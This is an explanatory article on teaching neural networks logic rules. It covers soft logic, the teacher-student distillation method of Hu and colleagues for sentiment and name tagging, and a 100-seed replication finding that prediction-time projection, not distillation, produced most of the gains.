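# Training neural networks to follow logic rules: teacher-student distillation, related methods and how reliably the rules hold

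## Rules, degrees of truth and learning from a teacher

Neural networks usually learn from examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them or sentences labelled with their mood. The people who build a network often also know general rules about the task, such as that every shark is a fish. Since the late 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to train networks on these rules as well as examples. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method, which uses the rules to correct the network's own predictions and then trains the network to imitate the corrected version.

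A rule here means a logical statement about a network's inputs and outputs that the designer wants to be true. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) lists three reasons for using one: higher accuracy, less need for labelled examples, and outputs that are guaranteed to comply. These are separate benefits, since a method can produce an accurate network that still breaks the rule fairly often.

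### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network reads a film review and computes a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

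Training compares these probabilities with the true label, usually using the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training consists almost entirely of repeating these steps over many examples.

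That loss does not include the rule. When a network answers several yes-or-no questions about one input, the loss penalizes each wrong answer separately and adds no penalty for a combination of answers that the rule forbids. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) tested whether a network can learn a rule just from examples that all obey it, using a program that generates both the rules and the data sets. When the rule had two clauses per output variable, a standard network, which chose each output independently of the others, still broke the rule on 10.46% of its outputs. A more expressive network, which predicted the outputs one after another and took the earlier ones into account, broke it on only 1.12%, although it was never given the rule. So examples can teach much of a rule to a network with the right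 form, though even a 1.12% violation rate may be too high where violations have serious consequences.

### If P then Q

Most of the rules in this field have the form "if P then Q". Giunchiglia and colleagues give the example that, for every picture, if it shows a shark, then it shows a fish. A network with separate outputs for "shark" and "fish" can give four combinations of answers for each picture, and only "shark" without "fish" breaks the rule.

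| P: "shark" | Q: "fish" | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the lower two rows, the picture shows no shark, so the rule counts as satisfied. A network that never outputs "shark" therefore satisfies the rule on every picture.

The rule applies to every x, but training uses individual pictures. Replacing x with a particular picture gives a grounding of the rule, so a thousand pictures give a thousand groundings. A hard rule requires every grounding to be true, while a soft rule allows violations but penalizes them. The rule weight, λ, sets the size of the penalty, and Hu and colleagues treat a hard rule as one with infinite λ.

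### Degrees of truth

Gradient descent doesn't work well with rules that are only true or false. Take the rule "if it is a shark, it is a fish", and count any probability above 0.5 as a yes. If a network gives "shark" a probability of 0.9 and "fish" a probability of 0.3, the rule is false. Raising "fish" to 0.31 through a small change in the weights makes no difference. The truth value stays at 0 until "fish" crosses the threshold, where it jumps to 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Das Gupta and Sheng (2022) explain in *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* that a logical formula therefore has to take a continuous and differentiable form before it can serve as a loss.

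Soft logic supplies that form by replacing true and false with numbers from 0 to 1 and the logical connectives with arithmetic. Hu and colleagues use the first three formulas below. The fourth appears in a comparison of such logics, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). It also follows from the other three if "if A then B" is read as "not A, or B".

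| Statement | Soft truth value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − A |
| A and B | max(A + B − 1, 0) |
| A or B | min(A + B, 1) |
| if A then B | min(1 − A + B, 1) |

These formulas reproduce ordinary logic when the inputs are all 0 or 1, and give degrees of truth for values in between. For the network above, the shark rule has a soft truth value r of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. Raising "fish" to 0.31 now raises r to 0.41, as does lowering "shark" by 0.01, so gradient descent can increase r in either way. For a second picture with "shark" at 0.2 and "fish" at 0.6, the sum is 1.4, which the formula caps at 1. The rule is fully satisfied, and small changes to either value don't affect r.

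These formulas, which go back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, are one choice among several, and the choice affects training. If A is 0.4 and B is 0.5, for example, the formula for "and" gives 0, and it still gives 0 after a small increase in either. It has a slope only where A and B sum to more than 1. This region shrinks quickly as conditions are added. *Time to Reason* (2026), a study of rules about sequences of events, cites a proof that n conditions joined in this way yield a slope only when their average exceeds (n − 1)/n, which covers a fraction 1/n! of all possible combinations of values, or 1/120 for five conditions. Hu and colleagues therefore also use a second version of "and", which averages its parts. Every part then gets a slope, but a true statement joined to a false one scores 0.5, whereas in ordinary logic the result is false.

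Apparently no formula avoids the trade-off entirely. Affeldt and colleagues explain that a logic meant for training should reward gradual improvement, so that the value of "A and B" rises whenever either part rises. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, recall a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation on two numbers can meet this requirement while also giving "A and A" the same value as A and producing the same result however a longer list is grouped. Anyone who turns a rule into a loss therefore has to choose which of the three requirements to give up. Taking the smaller of the two values fails the first, multiplying them fails the second (0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25), and averaging two at a time fails the third.

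### Learning from a teacher

A soft truth value can go straight into the loss as a penalty. The teacher-student method takes a longer route, for which we need a way to say how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each class, take the logarithm of the ratio between the first probability and the second; then average these logarithms, weighting each class by its first probability:

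KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Suppose q gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and p gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(q‖p) is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of p and q, and swapping them in this example gives about 0.31.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to produce probabilities close to those of another, the teacher. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used the idea to compress large collections of models into smaller, faster models, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave it its present name and form. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat",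 for which the teacher gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. A student that matches these numbers also learns that this cat looks somewhat like a fox.

Hinton and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, softened to make the small ones count for more, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After the researchers adjusted one number in its output layer, it misread only 14, though they chose the adjustment using the test set, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. Even the unadjusted result shows that a teacher can pass on something missing from the student's own examples,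 which is also the goal when teaching a network a rule.

In practice the student learns from labels and teacher together. Its loss is a weighted sum:

(1 − π) × (loss against the true label) + π × (loss against the teacher's probabilities)

The imitation weight π sets how much the student learns from the teacher relative to the labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher.

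### Making a teacher out of a constraint

Ordinary distillation needs a good teacher, normally a bigger network that has already been trained. Someone who has only a rule can instead build a substitute from the model itself, using posterior regularization, which Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) set out in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. They illustrate it with a program that learns to tag each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from few or no labelled sentences. The rule is that a sentence should have at least one verb. Each round of training starts with the model's current probabilities p over possible taggings and finds the probabilities q that are closest to p, in KL divergence, among those for which the expected number of verbs is at least one. The model then updates towards q.

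The step from p to q is called a projection. Its solution multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential factor that favours compliance, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate taggings of a sentence, which contain no verb, one verb and two verbs respectively. The expected number of verbs is 0.7, which is too low. Multiplying the probabilities by 1, 1.58 and 2.5 and rescaling gives roughly 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, which raises the expected number to 1.

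The tagging without a verb still has a third of the probability. Ganchev and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint holds only in expectation, and they accept this because enforcing it on every tagging would make their model much harder to compute with. Hu and colleagues combined the projection with distillation by using the student's own output, after the rules have shifted it, as the teacher.

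### Where a rule can act

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a taxonomy of ways to add prior knowledge, divides the learning pipeline into the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm and the final trained model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) links the last three, in order, to the designer's choice of architecture, loss function and output post-processing. Rules added through the training data also reach the network through the loss, so a rule can act in these three places.

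The first is training, either through a teacher or through a rule penalty, which is a term in the loss that grows as the network violates the rule. Semantic loss is one such penalty, computed from the probability of satisfying the rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that such methods cannot guarantee compliance. Training only moves the weights toward satisfying the rule, and new inputs may differ from the training inputs.

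A rule can also correct the output at prediction time. Ganchev and colleagues suggest using q in place of p because weights that satisfied a constraint in training might not satisfy it on new text. A stricter version passes the output to a solver, which replaces any forbidden answer with the nearest permitted one. That requires the rule to be available, and fast enough to evaluate, every time the network runs.

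The remaining place to put rules is the network's structure. In the late 1980s and 1990s, systems such as KBANN and CIL²P built whole networks out of rules, with neurons for facts and conclusions, and then trained them on examples. Rules written into the weights can fade during training, which *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) gives as a reason to prefer learning them through the loss. More recent designs put the rule in a fixed final layer that can produce only permitted outputs.

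Guaranteed compliance is a poor guide to accuracy. In experiments by Buleshnyi and colleagues, solver repair and a built-in output layer both removed every violation. At two clauses per variable, repair raised accuracy over the standard network by 3.86% and the layer raised it by 1.02%, while the sequential network, which does not guarantee compliance, raised it by 7.48%. The gain from repair also fell from 5.29% with 80 training examples to 1.70% with 16,000, when the network had already learned more from the data.

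## A sentiment classifier taught that the clause after "but" decides

Hu and colleagues first tested their method by training a network to classify short reviews as positive or negative. Sentences such as "The acting is superb, but the story goes nowhere" are hard to classify because they contain strong positive and negative words. The rule for these sentences is that the clause after "but" carries the overall sentiment, so "A but B" should get the same label as B alone.

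The base network is a design that Yoon Kim published in 2014. It turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and slides small filters along the sentence, each of which responds to certain short runs of words. It then computes the class scores from only the strongest response of each filter. This discards the position of the response, so the network keeps little information about whether the praise or the complaint came last, which is a weakness when the clause after "but" should decide.

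### The rule as a number

The projection needs a soft truth value r for each label the sentence could get. "The same label as B" means that if the sentence is positive then B is positive, and if B is positive then the sentence is positive. For the truth value of "B is positive", Hu and colleagues run the student on clause B by itself and take the probability b that it gives to "positive".

The rule joins the two implications with the "and" that averages its parts. If the sentence is labeled "positive", the first implication has the value b and the second 1, so r = (1 + b)/2. If it is labeled "negative", the values are 1 and 1 − b, so r = (2 − b)/2. With b = 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.6 for "positive" and 0.9 for "negative". A sentence without "but" satisfies the rule whatever its label, so the teacher's prediction for it is identical to the student's.

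The rule only links the student's prediction for the whole sentence to its prediction for clause B, and contains no information about which words are positive. It therefore helps when the student classifies clause B more accurately than the whole sentence.

### Deriving the teacher

The teacher q should stay close to the student p and should also satisfy the rules, at least on average. Hu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

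minimise KL(q‖p) + C · Σ ξ, over q and ξ ≥ 0

subject to λ(1 − E_q[r]) ≤ ξ for each grounding of each rule

E_q[r] is the expected truth value of the rule under q. In the example it is 0.6 times the teacher's probability of "positive" plus 0.9 times its probability of "negative". The slack ξ measures how far q falls short of fully satisfying the rule, and C is the penalty per unit of slack.

Hu and colleagues solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Since slack costs something, the best ξ is always the smallest one allowed, λ(1 − E_q[r]), which is never negative because r is at most 1. Substituting it leaves a problem in q alone:

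minimise Σ_y q(y) · [ ln( q(y) / p(y) ) + Σ Cλ(1 − r(y)) ]

The inner sum runs over the rules. Moving it inside the logarithm gives

Σ_y q(y) · ln( q(y) / ( p(y) · exp(−Σ Cλ(1 − r(y))) ) )

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between q and the expression in the denominator, rescaled to sum to 1. It is smallest when the two match, so the solution is

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−Σ Cλ(1 − r(y)))

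With the infinite λ of a hard rule, any output that breaks the rule gets a probability of exactly 0.

The formula has the same shape as the one Ganchev and colleagues derived. In their example about verbs, one has to search for the factor that brings the expected number of verbs to one. Hu and colleagues instead fix the exponent in advance through C and λ, so the teacher takes very little computation, but they give up control over how well q satisfies a soft rule.

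Suppose the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 for the sentence about the superb acting and 0.2 for the clause "the story goes nowhere". Hu and colleagues set C to 6, and λ to 1 for soft rules.

| Label | Student p | r | exp(−6(1 − r)) | Product | Teacher q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.054 | 0.20 |
| negative | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.549 | 0.220 | 0.80 |

The student would have called the sentence positive, and the teacher calls it negative.

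In a footnote, Hu and colleagues mention an alternative that they say is probably more intuitive. It uses the stricter Łukasiewicz "and", which makes the rule's truth value b for "positive" and 1 − b for "negative", or 0.2 and 0.8 here. The teacher then assigns "positive" a probability of about 0.04 instead of 0.20.

The choice of "and" determines how strongly the rule can shift the teacher away from the student. With the averaging version, the teacher's odds of "positive" equal the student's odds times exp(6(b − 0.5)). With the strict version, the multiplier is exp(12(b − 0.5)), the same as if C had doubled. The averaging version can change the odds by a factor of at most e³, or about 20, so if the student gives a sentence 0.96 for "positive", the teacher still gives it 0.54 even when b is 0. The strict version can change the odds by a factor of about 400. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018),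 in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, reran the released code and describe its rule in the strict form, so the published accuracies may not come from exactly the teacher that the published formula describes.

### The training loop

The teacher has no weights of its own. Training rebuilds it from the student at every step:

1. Take a small batch of training sentences and compute the student's probabilities p.
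2. For each sentence with "but", also run the student on clause B. Compute r for both labels, and from it the teacher's probabilities q.
3. Hold q fixed and take one step of gradient descent on the combined loss against the label and q, weighted by π.
4. Go on to the next batch, whose teacher comes from the updated student.

With cross-entropy, the two parts of the loss are equivalent to training the student on a single target, (1 − π) × label + π × q. The imitation weight π grows during training. For sentiment, it is 1 − 0.95^t in epoch t (an epoch is one full pass through the training data), so it rises from 0.05 in the first epoch to 0.40 in the tenth and 0.64 in the twentieth. It starts low because an untrained student makes poor predictions, so a teacher built from it adds little to the labels.

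The growing weight matters most where the rule and the label disagree. Suppose the example sentence is an exception to the rule and has the label "positive", while the teacher's probability for "positive" stays at 0.20. The target for "positive" is 0.68 in the tenth epoch and 0.49 in the twentieth, when the rule slightly outweighs the label.

After training, either p or q can make the predictions, and Hu and colleagues report results for both. Using q means running the network a second time, on clause B. That takes little extra computation here, but using q could be impractical if applying the rule required searching a large database or asking a human expert.

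### Results on sentiment

The experiments used three data sets. SST2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews. Training also used SST2's labels for phrases within the sentences. MR has 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, and CR has 3,775 customer reviews of products. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Data set | Base network | Student | Teacher |
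|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| MR | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| CR | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

Only one system compared in the 2016 paper did better on SST2, with 89.4%, and it used several sets of word vectors and more layers. In *logicnn*, the released code for this experiment, Hu reports similar averages of about 89.3% for the teacher and 88.7% for the student.

The student's 1.6-point gain on SST2 amounts to about 29 more test sentences classified correctly. Krishna and colleagues report that 11.5% of the test set, or about 210 sentences, has the form "A but B". The final projection from student to teacher can change the answer only on these sentences, and it corrects a net total of about 9.

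The gains on MR and CR are much smaller than on SST2, although about 15% of the sentences in each data set contain "but". SST2's phrase labels may partly explain the difference, because training on labelled phrases should make a network better at classifying clause B on its own, which the rule relies on. Chance may also play a part, since the SST2 figures don't include any measure of variation between runs. When Krishna and colleagues averaged over 100 runs, the gain on SST2 shrank and nearly all of it came from the projection.

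Hu and colleagues also compared distillation with other ways of adding the same rule on SST2.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base network, no rule | 87.2 |
| Feed the network only the clause after "but" | 87.3 |
| Rule penalty on the distance between the predictions for sentence and clause | 87.5 |
| Train without the rule, then project at prediction time | 87.9 |
| Train the projected output directly | 88.3 |
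| Train the projected output directly, then distil it into a plain network | 87.9 |
| Distil throughout training, predict with the student | 88.8 |
| Distil throughout training, predict with the teacher | 89.3 |

The most informative comparison is between the student, which predicts without the rule, and the network that trained without the rule and had it applied only at prediction time. The student scores 0.9 points higher. This suggests that distillation moved some of the rule into the weights, though the difference is only about 16 sentences.

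Training the projected output q directly makes the loss depend only on q, so the underlying network p can get worse as long as the projection compensates. Without the projection, that network reached only 85.1% accuracy, below the base network. The rule's truth values come from the same network's prediction for clause B, so they became less accurate too. Distillation avoids this by training p to match both the labels and q.

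The last of the 2016 sentiment experiments trained the network on fewer labeled sentences. At 5% of the training set, for example, it learned from 346 sentences and their phrases. Some runs also used the remaining sentences without their labels. This works because the teacher's part of the loss doesn't depend on labels.

| Share of labelled sentences | 5% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
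| Base network | 79.9 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| Student | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| Teacher | 82.5 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| Posterior regularization, with unlabelled sentences | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.6 | – |
| Student, with unlabelled sentences | 81.7 | 83.3 | 84.7 | – |
| Teacher, with unlabelled sentences | 82.7 | 84.2 | 85.7 | – |

When labels were scarce, the rule made up for many of the missing ones. The teacher with 5% of the labels did better than the base network with 10%, and the teacher with 10% did slightly better than the base network with 30%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rule helps more when labels are scarce, since the teacher's lead over the base network falls from 2.6 points with 5% of the labels to 2.3 with 10% and 2.0 with 30%. I would not put much weight on that trend, because the teacher's lead is 2.1 points with all the labels and the student's lead does not decline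 steadily.

Unlabelled sentences added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The earlier form of posterior regularization, which applied the rule only through the unlabelled sentences, scored 1.1 to 1.2 points lower than the teacher that used the same data.

### Tagging names

The second task, named entity recognition, involves rules that connect several outputs. The network has to find the names in a text and classify them as people, locations, organisations or miscellaneous. It tags each word with B for the beginning of a name, I for the inside, E for the end, S for a single-word name, or O for a word outside any name. Every tag except O also includes one of the four classes, which makes 17 possible tags. In "She joined the Washington Post", the last two words should get B-ORG and E-ORG.

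The base network reads the sentence in both directions, so its output for each word can draw on the whole sentence. But it chooses each word's tag separately, so it can produce a sequence that makes no sense, such as a B-PER followed by an I-ORG. Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) counted such mistakes for a tagger of this kind in *Computationally Efficient NER Taggers with Combined Embeddings and Constrained Decoding*. They used the development set of CoNLL-2003, the collection of news text that Hu and colleagues also used. In about 51,600 words and punctuation marks, the tagger made only 125 illegal transitions. Of these, 114 shifted an entity, and 46 of those shifts caused errors.

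Hu and colleagues added two kinds of rules. The tag-order rules forbid illegal transitions. They are hard rules, with infinite λ, because they follow from the definition of the tags. The list rule is soft. Items in the same list usually belong to the same class. In "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona, 3. …", "Barcelona" could be a city or a football club, but if "Juventus" is clearly an organisation, "Barcelona" should be read as one too.

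The list rule's truth value, r, is 1 minus the distance between the class proposed for one item and the student's probabilities for its counterpart. If the student gives "Juventus" 0.9 for organisation and 0.1 for location, r is 0.86 when "Barcelona" is labelled an organisation and −0.27 when it is labelled a location. The ordinary Euclidean distance can reach 1.41 here, although Hu and colleagues state that the distance lies between 0 and 1, so r needs a floor at 0. With that floor, if the student's probability that "Barcelona" is an organisation is only 0.3, the teacher's is 0.99.

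A simple pattern search finds the lists by matching at least three numbered or dashed items made up of short runs of capitalised words. It misses many lists but rarely picks out a false one. Only about 1.7% of the names in the data occur in lists.

### Computing a teacher over whole sentences

For sentiment, computing the teacher's prediction takes two multiplications and a division. For tagging, the calculation has to cover every possible sequence of tags for a sentence. With 17 possible tags per word, a 12-word sentence has 17^12 sequences, about 580 trillion.

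The tag-order rules avoid this problem because each concerns only two neighbouring tags. Dynamic programming moves through the sentence from left to right and keeps a running total for each tag, which is the combined weight of all legal taggings so far that end in that tag. At the next word, it computes each new tag's total by adding the totals of the permitted previous tags and multiplying the sum by the student's probability for the new tag. For 12 words this takes a few thousand operations. Combining these totals with those from a similar pass from right to left gives the teacher's probabilities for each word.

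This shortcut doesn't work for Ganchev and colleagues' verb rule, because whether a sentence contains a verb depends on all of its tags.

For longer-range rules, Hu and colleagues approximate q with Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts from some tagging, picks a word, and draws a new tag for it from the teacher's probabilities while keeping the other tags fixed. After many passes over the sentence, how often a word has had each tag approximates the teacher's probability of that tag for that word. The method suits soft rules better than hard ones. For example, to get from B-ORG E-ORG to S-LOC O, it would have to change both tags at once, because changing either one alone gives an illegal sequence with probability zero.

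### Why the student kept so little

The measure for this task is F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of names marked by the network that are correct and the percentage of true names that it finds.

| Rules | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 89.55 | – |
| Tag order | 89.80 | 91.11 |
| Tag order and lists | 89.93 | 91.18 |

The tag-order rules raised the teacher's score by 1.56 points and the student's by 0.25. The student thus kept about a sixth of the teacher's gain, or just under a quarter with both kinds of rules, compared with about three quarters on SST2. Hu and colleagues explain that the rules connect neighbouring tags and sometimes several sentences, so it helps to compute the tags jointly, as the teacher does but the student does not.

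A small example shows what gets lost. Take the headline "Washington Post Filled at Last", which could be about a newspaper or a job. For "Washington", suppose the student gives 0.4 to B-ORG, 0.3 to S-LOC and 0.3 to S-PER. For "Post" it gives 0.5 to E-ORG and 0.5 to O. Because it treats the two words as independent, half of its total probability falls on illegal pairs, such as B-ORG followed by O. The teacher removes those pairs and rescales the rest:

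| "Washington" | "Post" | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | E-ORG | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| S-LOC | O | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| S-PER | O | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| illegal pairs | | 0.50 | 0 |

The teacher's most probable tagging labels "Washington Post" as the newspaper. But the student outputs a separate set of probabilities for each word, so at best it can match the teacher's probabilities word by word. Those are unchanged for "Washington", and for "Post" they are 0.4 for E-ORG and 0.6 for O. A student that matches them perfectly picks B-ORG for "Washington" and O for "Post", which is illegal because the organisation has no end tag. The share of its probability on illegal pairs falls from 50% to 48%. The later section on valid paths and rankings covers this limit for networks with independent outputs in general.

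Liang, Daumé and Klein (2008), in *Structure Compilation*, studied the same kind of transfer, from a model that scores neighbouring tags together to one that tags each word separately. They proved that the loss has three parts. One part, which they call coherence, is the KL divergence between the joint model's probabilities for whole taggings and the product of its probabilities for each word's tag. For a chain of tags, coherence equals the sum of the mutual information between neighbouring tags, which measures how much knowing one tag reduces uncertainty about the next.

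The coherence loss is 0.67 in the headline, but Liang and colleagues measured an average of only 0.009 per word on CoNLL-2003. When they chose each word's tag separately, using the joint model's probabilities for that word, F1 fell from 76.3 to 76.0. So choosing tags independently probably accounts for only part of the 1.31-point gap between Hu and colleagues' teacher and student. The joint model's probabilities already took the neighbouring tags into account, whereas a student has to arrive at similar numbers from the words alone.

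The student may also have had few chances to learn the tag-order rules. They change its probabilities only where it gives illegal sequences some weight, and it presumably does that rarely on training sentences it has largely learned. More text might help. Liang and colleagues had their joint model tag up to 200,000 extra examples from the *New York Times* and trained the separate tagger on the results. The separate tagger recovered the whole loss for parts of speech and more than half of it for names. Hu and colleagues report no experiment with unlabelled text on this task.

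They also report no satisfaction rates. The teacher obeys the tag-order rules by construction, but the F1 scores don't show how many illegal sequences the student still produced. Even the F1 evidence is weak for the list rule, which added 0.07 points to the teacher's score and 0.13 to the student's, while similar taggers in later work varied by about 0.25 points (one standard deviation) from run to run.

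### Tag order without distillation

Later work suggests that the tag-order rules don't need a teacher during training. *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (Lester, Pressel and colleagues, 2020) trained a tagger on labels alone and blocked illegal tag transitions only during prediction. It compared this tagger with the usual solution, a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that learns a score for every pair of neighbouring tags. The reported F1 scores are averages over ten runs.

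| Data set | CRF | Rule at prediction time only |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 91.61 | 91.44 |
| WNUT-17 | 40.33 | 40.59 |
| Snips | 96.04 | 96.07 |
| OntoNotes | 87.43 | 86.13 |

The simpler tagger trained in about half the time, and its score differed significantly from the CRF's only on OntoNotes. Lester and colleagues looked for the reason in ambiguous words, which take different tags in different places. The previous tag leaves only one legal choice for about 71% of these words in CoNLL-2003, but for only 16% in OntoNotes. Names in OntoNotes also more often begin and end with ambiguous words, so a tagger has to choose among several legal sequences. The tag-order rules don't help it choose, whereas a CRF can learn which legal sequences are more common.

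## The "but" rule retested over 100 training runs

The 2016 results suggested that distillation had moved much of the "but" rule into the student's weights. To test this, Krishna and colleagues ran the released code 100 times for each version of the method and averaged the results. Nearly all of the improvement came from applying the rule at prediction time. Without that step, the student did little better than a network trained on labels alone.

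### How much a random seed matters

Training a neural network is partly random. A random number generator sets the initial weights, shuffles the training examples and selects which parts of the network to switch off at each step (a common technique called dropout). The seed is the number that starts the generator. Changing the seed changes the final weights, and therefore the network's answers on some of the test sentences.

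Krishna and colleagues first trained the base network alone, on whole sentences without the phrase labels. Over 100 seeds, its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, so the best run classified 68 more test sentences correctly than the worst. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.75 points. Two runs of this network would then differ by more than the student's published gain of 1.6 points about one time in eight. This is only a rough guide, because the published gain came from networks that also trained on phrase labels, which may make the results steadier.

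Small effects need many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use a standard formula for the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. When σ is 0.75, detecting a difference of 1.6 points takes about five runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 130.

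Pretrained models can vary much more between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained financial news classifiers with 100 random seeds each. BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, averaged 88% accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, while the accuracy of older statistical methods barely changed from seed to seed. Resampling the test set, the usual way to get error bars, gave BERT a standard deviation of only 0.5 points and so missed most of the uncertainty. Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model separately,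 and some runs may have failed to train properly, so results from careful fine-tuning should vary less. Still, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22) over five seeds on one standard language task.

### Projection did most of the work

For the main comparison, Krishna and colleagues used the same settings as Hu and colleagues, including the phrase labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy published in 2016, followed by the average over 100 seeds.

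| All test sentences | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 87.2 → 87.66 | 88.8 → 87.97 |
| With projection | 87.9 → 88.73 | 89.3 → 88.77 |

On average, distillation alone added 0.31 points, far less than the published 1.6, while projection alone added 1.07, compared with a published 0.7. Distillation added only 0.04 points to a network that already used projection. Hu's notes on the released code list an average of about 88.7% for the student, well above the 87.97% that Krishna and colleagues found, and the difference remains unexplained.

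The effect is clearer on the roughly 210 test sentences of the form "A but B".

| "But" sentences, average | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 80.25 | 82.17 |
| With projection | 89.56 | 89.13 |

Projection alone corrects a net of about 20 of these sentences, and distillation alone corrects about a fifth as many, or about four. If distillation had put the rule into the weights, the student would have come close to 89.56% without projection at prediction time.

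Part of the reason may be that the teacher and student rarely differ. Only 11.1% of the training sentences and 3.5% of the phrases contain the "A but B" structure, and imitating the teacher produces no gradient on the rest. On a "but" sentence, the student also trains on the correct label, so the teacher can add little once the student has learned it.

### What pretraining teaches without the rule

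Krishna and colleagues also tried a network with better word vectors but without the rule. The base network gives a word the same vector in every sentence. ELMo, a language model from 2018, computes the vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "superb" can depend on a "but" that comes later. The researchers fed ELMo's vectors into the same small classifier and trained on whole sentences only.

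| Trained on whole sentences | All test sentences | "But" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 85.98 | 78.69 |
| Base network with projection | 86.54 | 83.40 |
| Student | 86.11 | 79.04 |
| Teacher | 86.62 | 83.32 |
| ELMo | 88.89 | 86.51 |
| ELMo with projection | 88.96 | 87.20 |

ELMo raised accuracy on "but" sentences by 7.8 points, compared with 4.7 for projection. Neither adding projection to ELMo nor using distillation without ELMo made a statistically significant difference. About 60% of ELMo's overall improvement came from sentences with "but" or a negation, which accounted for only 35% of the base network's errors. So ELMo seems to have helped with sentence structure in particular, as well as with sentiment in general.

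The rule can still beat pretraining when the network judges single clauses well. With phrase labels, the base network with projection reached 89.56% accuracy on "but" sentences, higher than either ELMo result, though ELMo did not have those labels. Projection also improved accuracy about twice as much with phrase labels as without them. This supports the idea that the rule's benefit depends on how accurately the network classifies clause B.

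Another test compared each network's predictions with the same predictions after projection to fit the rule. The average KL divergence between the two on "but" sentences was 0.27 for the base network, 0.26 for the student and 0.13 for ELMo. Distillation trains the student to reduce this divergence on the training sentences, but on test sentences the student's divergence was almost the same as the base network's. This is probably the most direct evidence that distillation encoded little of the rule in the student's weights.

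Later work found similar behaviour in other pretrained models. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) tracked the sentiment that a language model predicts as a sentence unfolds, and found that this sentiment often reverses at the word "but". *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) examined a BERT classifier trained on SST2 without the rule. On 410 "but" sentences, its accuracy was 84.63% given the whole sentence and 84.39% given only clause B. However, the study focused on sentences whose label agrees with clause B and conflicts with clause A. These sentences already fit the rule, so they provide little evidence about how BERT handles exceptions.

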